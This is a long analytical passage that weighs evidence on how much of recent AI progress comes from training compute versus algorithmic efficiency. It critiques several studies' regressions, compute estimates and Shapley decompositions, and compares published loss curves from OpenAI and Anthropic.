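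The 16-month figure strongly influenced AI forecasting. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020, which predicted human-level AI around the 2050s, relied on it to estimate the pace of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that this estimate was the forecast's main mistake, because efficiency then grew by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. The essay attributes the error to how easy AlexNet was to match. However, halving every 16 months corresponds to growth of 68% a year, and the forecast used a lower number because Cotra expected slower progress on harder and less well-defined tasks. That adjustment explains part of the error, and the table above suggests that the ease of matching AlexNet explains little of the rest. A nine-month doubling time would have given about 150% a year, much closer to the observed rate.

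### Objections to the study

In online discussions of the paper, readers asked how the data could separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. Researchers tend to use more compute every year, and if compute had risen at a perfectly steady rate, the two effects would be impossible to separate. One of the study's authors agreed that the estimate depends on differences in compute between models from the same year. These differences are large enough to estimate the main effects, but relying on them risks bias. If the teams with the most compute also had the best methods, some of the improvement from those methods is attributed to compute.

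The same-year differences are too small to show whether compute and algorithms reinforce each other, for example because a new method makes extra compute more valuable. The formula assumes that one can replace the other. The author warned against using it for models with an unusual combination of compute, data and methods for their time, but the Shapley decomposition depends on such combinations. In the example above, the 45% and 55% are only as reliable as the formula's predictions of accuracy for 2012 methods with 100 times AlexNet's compute and for 2017 methods with the same compute as AlexNet.

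Other readers objected that more compute also leads to better algorithms, because researchers find them by running experiments. If chips had stopped improving in 2011, they argued, researchers would never have discovered or tested many of the later methods. A defender of the result replied that most of these experiments are small, so a ban on the largest training runs would do little to slow algorithmic research. Another participant doubted this, since some techniques may need testing at large scale, and even modest experiments now use a lot of compute by past standards. The study can't be used to predict what would happen if compute were restricted, because its formula assumes that algorithms improve over time whether or not anyone has the compute to develop them. Its estimated shares are therefore useful mainly for forecasts in which the trends in compute and algorithms both continue.

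ImageNet may also exaggerate algorithmic progress. Researchers could test each idea directly on the benchmark and keep whatever raised the score, including tricks that don't help with other images. The formula counts all of these as better algorithms. The author who replied called ImageNet-1k a bad benchmark, and said older models had no results on the better ones. The same author expected algorithmic progress towards general AI to be slower than on ImageNet, partly because researchers can't check ideas against that goal as quickly. The later estimate for language models, a doubling roughly every eight months, shows no such slowdown, although predicting text is also a task on which researchers can measure every change.

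## The view that compute still explains most of the lead at the frontier

The estimates for language models and for image classifiers both assume that models released on the same day are equally efficient. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) dropped that assumption in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and asked whether some developers get more out of the same compute than others. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that some developers do have an advantage, but that training compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, among the best models of their time. This is the strongest recent case for compute, although the frontier result depends heavily on how much compute went into GPT-4.5, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

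### Splitting a score into four parts

Most of the models come from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face ran for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Mertens and colleagues added proprietary models from other lists. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. They left out ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, because the dataset doesn't include the compute these models use while working out an answer.

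They then fitted this regression:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction, so the left side is the log-odds of a right answer. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.789. "Period" and "developer" are fixed effects, amounts that the regression adds for every model from the same period or developer. There are three periods of nine to twelve months. Ten major developers have their own effects, and the others fall into three groups by the average compute of their models. The remainder is the part that compute, period and developer don't explain.

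Dividing an effect by 0.789 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The effect for the latest period, from July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692 relative to the earliest, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5, so a developer in the earliest period needed 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, which implies that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months. This is close to the doubling time of six to eight months that Ho and colleagues found.

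A Shapley decomposition of the differences among all 809 models attributes 32% to compute, 14% to developers, about 7% to shared progress and 47% to the remainder. These shares describe differences between models, not progress over time. Compute's share is large partly because compute varied so much. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th, while the release dates span only two and a half years.

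### What the 80 to 90% measures

To measure progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the top-scoring models in their earliest and latest periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The top score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. They estimated that compute rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, a 5,000-fold increase.

| Component | Contribution to the gain in log-odds |
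|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 |

Compute alone would have produced more than the whole gain, which leaves a negative remainder. About two-thirds of that remainder arises because Llama 2 70B scored better than the regression predicts for a Meta model with its compute. The rest arises because GPT-4.5 scored worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model with its compute.

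The 80 to 90% figure comes from a different calculation. The abstract by Mertens and colleagues describes it as a share of performance "differences", but they divided up each model's performance separately, attributing 77% to compute for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from their institute, more accurately calls it a share of performance. Such a share depends on the starting point, and the published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is a model trained with about 10^18 FLOP, nearly a million times less than Llama 2 70B. Starting from 10^21 FLOP would give 62% and 84%. The headline figure therefore means that compute accounts for most of the performance gap between a frontier model and a tiny one, which is a weaker claim than that it accounts for most recent progress.

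### Why efficiency matters more below the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15%. In early 2023 this was Google's Flan-UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP. Later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and developer-specific technique contributed about equally to this reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was about 8,000-fold.

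A simplified example shows how both findings can hold in the same data. Suppose a model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 30%, and methods then become ten times more efficient. One developer uses the new methods with 10^26 FLOP and scores 91%, based on the regression's slope. Effective compute has grown by four orders of magnitude, three of which came from compute, so compute's share is 75%. Another developer uses the same methods to score 30% with 10^22 FLOP. Better methods account for all of that tenfold reduction in compute, even though the efficiency gain is the same in both cases.

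But the 50-fold figure overstates what better methods achieved. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15.6 billion parameters, which had learned from 8 trillion tokens, and retraining the smaller network on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*). The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining. Training the original model took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, six times more than Flan-UL2. Deriving each smaller model took up to 40 times fewer tokens than training it from scratch, but Muralidharan and colleagues put the compute saving for the whole family of three models at only 1.8-fold.

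Some of the efficiency below the frontier thus comes from compute that a developer used earlier on a larger model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the same problem for small models that learn from text written by larger ones, and leaves open whether the larger model's compute should count.

Falling prices are an even looser guide. Tadepalli cites estimates that the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but those declines also reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions, distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and overtraining (using extra training compute on a small model so that it is cheap to run). The cause makes little difference to users. Once someone has paid to develop a frontier model, its abilities become cheap to reproduce, and Mertens and colleagues point out that this is true for malicious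 actors too.

### Compute figures that companies don't publish

For leading proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts from *Models Table*, a catalogue by the analyst Alan Thompson (not their co-author Neil Thompson). They acknowledge that these counts are estimates but consider this a worthwhile trade-off for including these models. Figures for only 49 models came from this source, so the estimates probably affect the general slope less than they affect the frontier comparison, which depends on GPT-4.5.

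Alan Thompson (2026) infers the size of unpublished models from prices, available hardware, rumours and benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro. This is partly circular, since a high score can lead to a high compute estimate, which the regression then uses to explain the score. The method has had successes, such as Thompson's estimate of 3 trillion parameters for xAI's Grok-3, which matched the figure the company later disclosed. But Thompson says an estimate of 2 trillion means anything from roughly 1 to 3 trillion.

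GPT-4.5's training hardware provides a more independent check on its compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model in 2.66 million chip-hours on the H800, a close relative of the H100, which works out to about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. At the same rate, GPT-4.5 would have taken 1 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 8 to 37 times less than Mertens and colleagues assumed. The table shows how this changes compute's share of the gain if the regression's slope stays the same.

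| Estimate of GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Compute's part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10^27 | 5,000-fold | 115% |
| Hardware, high | 5 × 10^26 | 620-fold | 87% |
| Hardware, low | 1 × 10^26 | 135-fold | 66% |
| Epoch AI, from benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 80-fold | 59% |

The lowest estimate deserves the least weight because Epoch AI inferred it from performance, and such inferences are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With the hardware-based figures, compute is still the largest contributor, but its share of GPT-4.5's performance falls from 88% to between 74% and 80%. That is close to the 77% for Llama 2 70B, so these figures don't support the claim that the frontier is becoming more dependent on compute.

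The starting point is also doubtful, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model than Llama 2 70B, in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. On the hardware-based figures, compute grew only 5- to 23-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. With a 7.5-fold gain in shared efficiency, compute accounts for 45 to 61% of the growth in effective compute.

In an appendix, Mertens and colleagues repeated the comparison without the estimated figures. The latest frontier model is then DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%, and compute contributes 1.5 in log-odds. The appendix gives a total gain of 2.5, but the gain calculated from the two scores is 1.8, which would make compute's share about 80%.

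However, this check seems to overstate DeepSeek-V3's compute. This mixture-of-experts model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but the appendix's compute figure, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches a calculation with all 671 billion. Counting only the active parameters gives 10^24.5 FLOP, just four times more than Llama 2 70B, and lowers compute's part of the gain to about a quarter. A quarter is not a fair estimate for the frontier in general, because DeepSeek-V3 is unusually efficient and learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model. Still, the lower figure means the appendix can't confirm the main result.

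Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute, and that progress at the frontier may slow if compute grows more slowly. The corrected figures for GPT-4.5 still support a large role for compute, but they allow for a larger advantage from better methods.

### What the developer effects absorb

Using a regression, Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times more efficiently than small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times. They call such advantages "secret sauce", which covers better data, private techniques and skilled engineering. Some of the estimates reflect how they counted compute. They included DeepSeek-V3's inactive parameters, which makes DeepSeek look less efficient, and left out the compute used to train the original model behind Minitron, which makes Nvidia look more efficient.

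In the split between compute and algorithms, private techniques count as algorithmic gains just as public ones do. In the frontier comparison, shared progress alone is equivalent to 7.5 times more compute, and including the difference between OpenAI and Meta raises that to about 17 times.

Developer effects can also hide progress over time. If a company released most of its models late in the period, the regression may attribute to the company improvements that the whole field had made by then. Mertens and colleagues tested this by replacing their three periods with quarters or with a smooth time trend, and the developer effects barely changed. But they had too few models to let each developer's effect vary over time, so the regression gives a developer the same advantage in every year, even though others may adopt its techniques within a year. Epoch AI notes that several companies followed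 OpenAI with reasoning models of their own, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months.

The estimates of shared progress do look unstable. The effects for the two later periods are almost identical, at 0.70 and 0.69, which would mean that the field as a whole made no progress between early and late 2024. The answer also depends on which models the regression includes:

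| Models included | Gain in log-odds per tenfold compute | Shared efficiency gain, earliest to latest period |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | 7.5-fold |
| 122 from major developers | 0.885 | 2.2-fold |
| The 61 smaller of these | 1.096 | 1.7-fold |
| The 61 larger of these | 0.467 | 51-fold |

The estimates for all 122 models and for the 61 smaller ones are statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Compute has its weakest effect, and shared progress its strongest, among the larger models, which matter most for the frontier. If compute has that weaker effect, even a 5,000-fold increase accounts for only 68% of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Overestimates of the largest models' compute could have made its effect look weaker, so this correction partly overlaps with the one for GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the effect of compute changed over time and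 found no significant difference, but that test doesn't show whether the effect varies with model size.

### Differences within a single developer

After accounting for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning could explain such gaps, and that developers may still have much to gain from better model design.

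If that is right, a company's "secret sauce" is mostly a set of methods that work for some of its models but not others, rather than a lasting advantage. But the unexplained remainder also includes errors in the data. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters instead of only the active ones raises its estimated compute 18-fold, which is nearly half of the 41-fold gap as a simple ratio and more than three-quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. Many of the models are also variants of one another. Mertens and colleagues found training-data figures for 211 base models, which underlie 770 leaderboard entries. When a variant had no figure of its own, they used its base model's. Two variants can therefore have the same recorded compute but very different scores, because one developer fine-tuned for the kind of question in the test and another for casual conversation.

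## The view that algorithms have caught up with or overtaken compute since 2023

Developers have increased the compute in the largest training runs about fivefold a year, so algorithms contribute more than compute to the growth in effective compute only if they raise efficiency faster than that. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year, but their data ended in 2023 and left out post-training, the training that follows text prediction. Newer estimates include later models and use benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training. Their main values range from sixfold to sixtyfold a year, although each has an uncertainty range that extends below fivefold. In December 2026, Anthropic added evidence from inside a leading company, stating that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains.

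### A common scale for capability

A single benchmark is useful only for a few years. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%, and at either end it can't show how far apart two models are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores:

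score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. σ is the logistic function from the image-recognition formula. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The scale needs a fixed point, so the team gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which correspond to WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

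This formula uses neither compute nor release date, so the scale doesn't depend on assumptions about the effect of either. It relies on one number to describe everything a model is good at. This works fairly well on the benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images.

### From capability to efficiency

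A second formula relates capability to training compute:

C = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute adds to capability, and b is what Ho, Denain and colleagues call algorithmic quality, which includes better data. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ only in scale. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 to capability.

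With k fixed, they calculated b for every other model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time. A developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)) to get the same yearly gain from compute alone. The paper's central estimate is therefore that efficiency rises about sixfold a year.

In the same figures, capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 a year in total, so algorithms account for 54% of the rise and compute for 46%. This split does not require a Shapley decomposition, because capability in this formula is a simple sum and the order of the inputs makes no difference. The part left for compute, 0.253 a year, corresponds to compute growing 4.5-fold a year. That is reassuringly close to the fivefold trend, although the two rates come from somewhat different sets of models.

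The result depends heavily on the slope k. If extra compute raises capability only a little, the formula attributes more of the observed progress to algorithms. The table shows the result for each family. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures and is not a published result.

| Family that supplies the slope | k | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) | Compute's share of the 0.55 |
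|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 45% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 53% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 27% |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 46% |

Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the slope from LLaMA 3.1, but they found no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the estimate would be four- or fivefold, and algorithms and compute would be about equal. This study's evidence that algorithms have overtaken compute therefore comes largely from four models in one family.

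Other versions of the analysis gave broadly similar rates. Measuring progress among the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable models, gave ninefold a year, with estimates from threefold to 40-fold. Adding distilled models gave fivefold a year. The team also looked for later models that matched an earlier model's performance with less compute. The median of these comparisons was about tenfold a year, but they ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the team considered this method less reliable than its main one.

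### Signs of a change in 2024

Ho, Denain and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress had changed. In the best fit, frontier capability rose by 0.352 a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterwards. If compute grew fivefold a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, compute added 0.27 a year in both periods, which is 77% of the gain before the break and 39% after it. The implied improvement in efficiency rises from 1.6-fold to 12-fold a year.

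If the break is real, it would be a clear case of algorithms overtaking compute. But it fell just short of the team's threshold for an acceleration, which was a doubling of the pace. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

Two OpenAI models show the same pattern. GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 on this scale, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting has 2.65, a gap of about a year of frontier progress. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so more training compute doesn't explain the gap. At the average slope, a developer using unchanged methods would need 28 times more training compute to get the same gain. However, GPT-5 at that setting uses far more compute per answer than GPT-4.5 does, and the formula counts only training compute. Some of the gain it attributes to better algorithms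 therefore comes from the extra compute used to produce answers.

### Reaching an old score with less compute

The highest estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress come from a simpler method, which an online analysis applied in December 2025 to models released since 2023. Its author combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. For each of twelve scores on the index, the author found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The slope shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell.

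The median slope was a 16-fold fall each year in the compute needed for a given score. An average that the author weighted towards scores with more data was 57-fold, which means the compute needed halves about every two months. Only three of the twelve slopes were below tenfold, but all twelve ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The author's overall estimate was a more cautious 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

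As a check, the author compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and did better on most tests. An 11-fold saving in that time corresponds to 47-fold a year, inside the range of 16 to 60. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and produced about seven times as much text on the same benchmarks. The base versions, before post-training, were about equally capable even though the newer one had used much less compute, so the saving doesn't come only from reasoning.

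A gap in the early data probably inflates some of the slopes. GPT-4 is the first model in the dataset to pass four scores, from 5 to 20, because weaker models from before 2023 are missing. Since GPT-4 was far better than a score of 5 required, a line that starts from its compute overstates how much compute that score once required, and so overstates the later reduction.

### The dispute over Llama 3.1 and Grok 3

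One critic argued that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drive the analysis's result. Both reached high scores partly because their developers used an enormous amount of compute. Matching them with less is easy, and doing so mainly shows that the original models used compute inefficiently. The critic proposed estimating the compute needed to catch up with Llama or Grok separately from that needed to catch up with the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

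Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet illustrate the problem. Grok 3 was the first model to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with much less estimated compute. The apparent tenfold improvement reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies rather than a week's advance in the state of the art, but fitting a line through their models counts it as progress.

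The author replied by repeating the calculation without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold, and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic accepted that this refuted the specific claim, but noted that the average fell a lot for the removal of only two data points, and that probably just one of them, Grok 3, caused the drop.

The critic's other objections still stand. The individual slopes vary so much that any average of them is unreliable. Newer models also look more efficient than they are, because developers increasingly train them on the kinds of questions used in benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data over time. The author conceded these points but replied that even the low end of the results was mostly above the old figure of threefold.

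The author and the critic disagreed less than their argument suggested. Both predicted how far the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient model from September 2025, would fall within a year. The author expected a 20-fold drop and the critic expected about 13-fold. The critic added that the forecast covers more than strictly algorithmic progress, since it also includes gains from tuning models to the index.

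### Catching up is easier than moving the frontier

Both sides of that dispute were discussing how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability. This is a different quantity from the contribution of algorithms to new capabilities, and is probably larger, because a developer that is catching up has advantages the leader lacks. It can train a small model on the output of a large one, it knows that the goal is achievable, and it often has some idea of how the leader got there.

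The log-share formula requires the rate at which better methods help the most capable models. Using the catch-up rate instead would credit algorithms with gains that depended on someone else's earlier spending on compute. The sixfold estimate in the Rosetta Stone paper is the better input because it follows the most capable models and leaves out those known to be distilled. That separation is imperfect, since companies rarely say whether they distilled a model. The paper mentions that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

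According to the catch-up analysis, the bias could also run the other way. If extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, matching a better algorithm with an older one could take an enormous amount of compute. The efficiency gain would then be larger at the frontier than below it. No one can observe this directly, because that would require training a frontier-sized model with outdated methods.

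### What the rates imply for the shares

In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gave a best guess that falls between these estimates. Ho thinks efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, when all training compute is counted, including post-training. Ho reached this figure by judgement rather than with a model. It is higher than most pre-training estimates because those largely miss improvements in post-training.

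Ho expects at least a severalfold gain partly because OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho derives a gain of two- to fivefold a year from how MMLU scores rise with compute. But Ho finds it hard to believe that a gain of tenfold a year could have continued for long. It would imply a difference in efficiency of about a million between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are almost six years apart but not that different in design. Better training data may explain part of the gap. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026), data contributed a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, and better models only 3.7-fold.

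The next table uses the log-share formula to convert yearly rates into shares, assuming compute grows fivefold a year. The shares are calculated here and don't appear in the studies.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | Doubling time | Compute's share | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2024 language-model study | 7.6 months | 59% | 41% |
| 6-fold | Rosetta Stone, main method | 4.6 months | 47% | 53% |
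| 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess | 3.6 months | 41% | 59% |
| 20-fold | Catch-up analysis, overall view | 2.8 months | 35% | 65% |

If algorithms improve 20-fold a year instead of threefold, compute's share falls only from 59% to 35%. Even at 60-fold, compute would keep 28%. At the ends of Ho's interval, twofold and 50-fold, its share would be 70% and 29%. The newer estimates make it more likely than not that algorithms now contribute more than compute, but compute still accounts for at least a quarter of the growth as long as developers keep increasing it fivefold a year.

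That condition may no longer hold. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If compute only doubled in a year and efficiency rose tenfold, compute would account for 23% of the progress.

### Anthropic's training runs

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to the post, Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have typically overestimated their compute.

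A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have grown 125-fold in three years. If such a model was released in March 2026, three years after GPT-4, and efficiency improved only threefold a year, the old and slow estimate, compute would account for at most 32% of the growth in effective compute since GPT-4. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the limit would be 18%.

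This result favors algorithms more than any of the statistical estimates do, but it applies only to models below the limit. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the limit applies only to "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, took 10^27 FLOP, compute's share of progress since GPT-4 would be about half with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a little under a third with a tenfold one. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each model, so outsiders can't tell which of these calculations applies to its best models.

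Kaplan also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. This is compatible with the same post's description of compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because a company uses compute for much more than its final training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, lists experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning among the other uses. Kaplan's claim is therefore about the compute that goes into a model, and is little evidence of how well Anthropic's researchers would have done with fewer chips.

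Anthropic has an interest in how people read these numbers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for frontier models. As 机器之心 reports, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10^25, and low compute figures support that argument. This interest makes independent confirmation more valuable, but it is no reason to think the figures are wrong, especially since a lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

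### How overestimated compute hides algorithmic progress

If outsiders have overestimated how much compute recent models used, they have probably underestimated how much algorithms contributed. Researchers measure how much better the new models are, subtract the improvement they would expect from the extra compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms, so an overestimate of compute makes them subtract too much.

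Suppose models' improvement over two years was equivalent to a 400-fold increase in effective compute. If researchers estimate that training compute grew 25-fold, they infer a 16-fold gain in efficiency, and compute's share is 54%. But if the newer model actually used a fifth of the estimated compute, training compute grew only fivefold, so the efficiency gain is 80-fold and compute's share is 27%. Uncertainty about GPT-4.5's compute had the same effect on the frontier comparison by Mertens and colleagues.

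An error of this kind matters only if it is larger for newer models than for older ones, because overestimating every model's compute fivefold would leave the estimated growth rate unchanged. A larger error for newer models is more plausible than a uniform one, since companies have become more secretive about training since 2023.

Overestimates of compute can also distort the slope, which has the opposite effect. If researchers overestimate compute most for the largest models, capability seems to rise too slowly with compute, and the regression attributes too much progress to algorithms. The Rosetta Stone estimate avoids this problem because its slope comes from Meta's open-weight models. Overestimates for other companies' models affect only its estimate of b, making algorithmic progress look too slow.

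Most of these datasets also favour algorithms because they count only pre-training compute. The catch-up analysis suggests that post-training added less than 10% to the compute used for the great majority of the models, with Grok 4 as an exception. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, leaving it out will make models look increasingly efficient.

### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

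Companies have also begun to publish how well their models predict text before any post-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released such figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to use the measure for shared safety limits, and Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the models' loss on this sample. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

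A loss curve can't show how much of this drop came from algorithmic progress, because more compute also lowers the loss. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pre-training. Around March 2026, on this account, it released a model that combined two years of accumulated research, then increased compute in several steps to use the capacity it had built up in the meantime. If that is right, part of the drop is delayed progress and part is due to more compute. Outsiders would need to know the training compute of each model on the curve to separate the two.

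The curve may be inaccurate too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. He also notes that the company admits its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

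Anthropic's models show no comparable jump. According to the values in 机器之心's report, the loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, or about 0.027 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, counting a November model that Anthropic hasn't released. That is less than twice the early pace. The sevenfold acceleration may therefore reflect OpenAI's recovery from a slow period more than a change across the field.

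For the split since 2023, the most useful part of the data is where the loss hardly moved. Anthropic compared the losses with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds with the Rosetta Stone method:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
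| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies used different test data, so their losses aren't comparable. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss stayed almost the same. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the extra size of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

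These comparisons are good evidence that larger pre-training runs did not produce most of the gains in this period. They are weaker evidence that better algorithms did, because reinforcement learning also takes compute and reasoning models use more compute per answer. The studies that count only pre-training compute attribute all 22 points to better methods. The share that better methods account for depends on how much compute OpenAI spent on post-training, which it hasn't disclosed.

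The companies could answer much of this themselves. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months and calls on them to publish the results.

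## The view that compute and algorithms cannot be cleanly separated

All the splits so far multiply the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency. That works if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (first posted November 2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, revised November 2026) tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. They conclude that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute used. If so, part of the progress that other studies credit to algorithms would not exist without the growth in compute, and there is no single correct way to divide that part between the two.

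Another argument for this view is that researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. The usual split leaves out that compute because it includes only the compute used to train the finished model.

### What the small experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

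| Newer method | Older method | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm, a cheaper form of rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09-fold |
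| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

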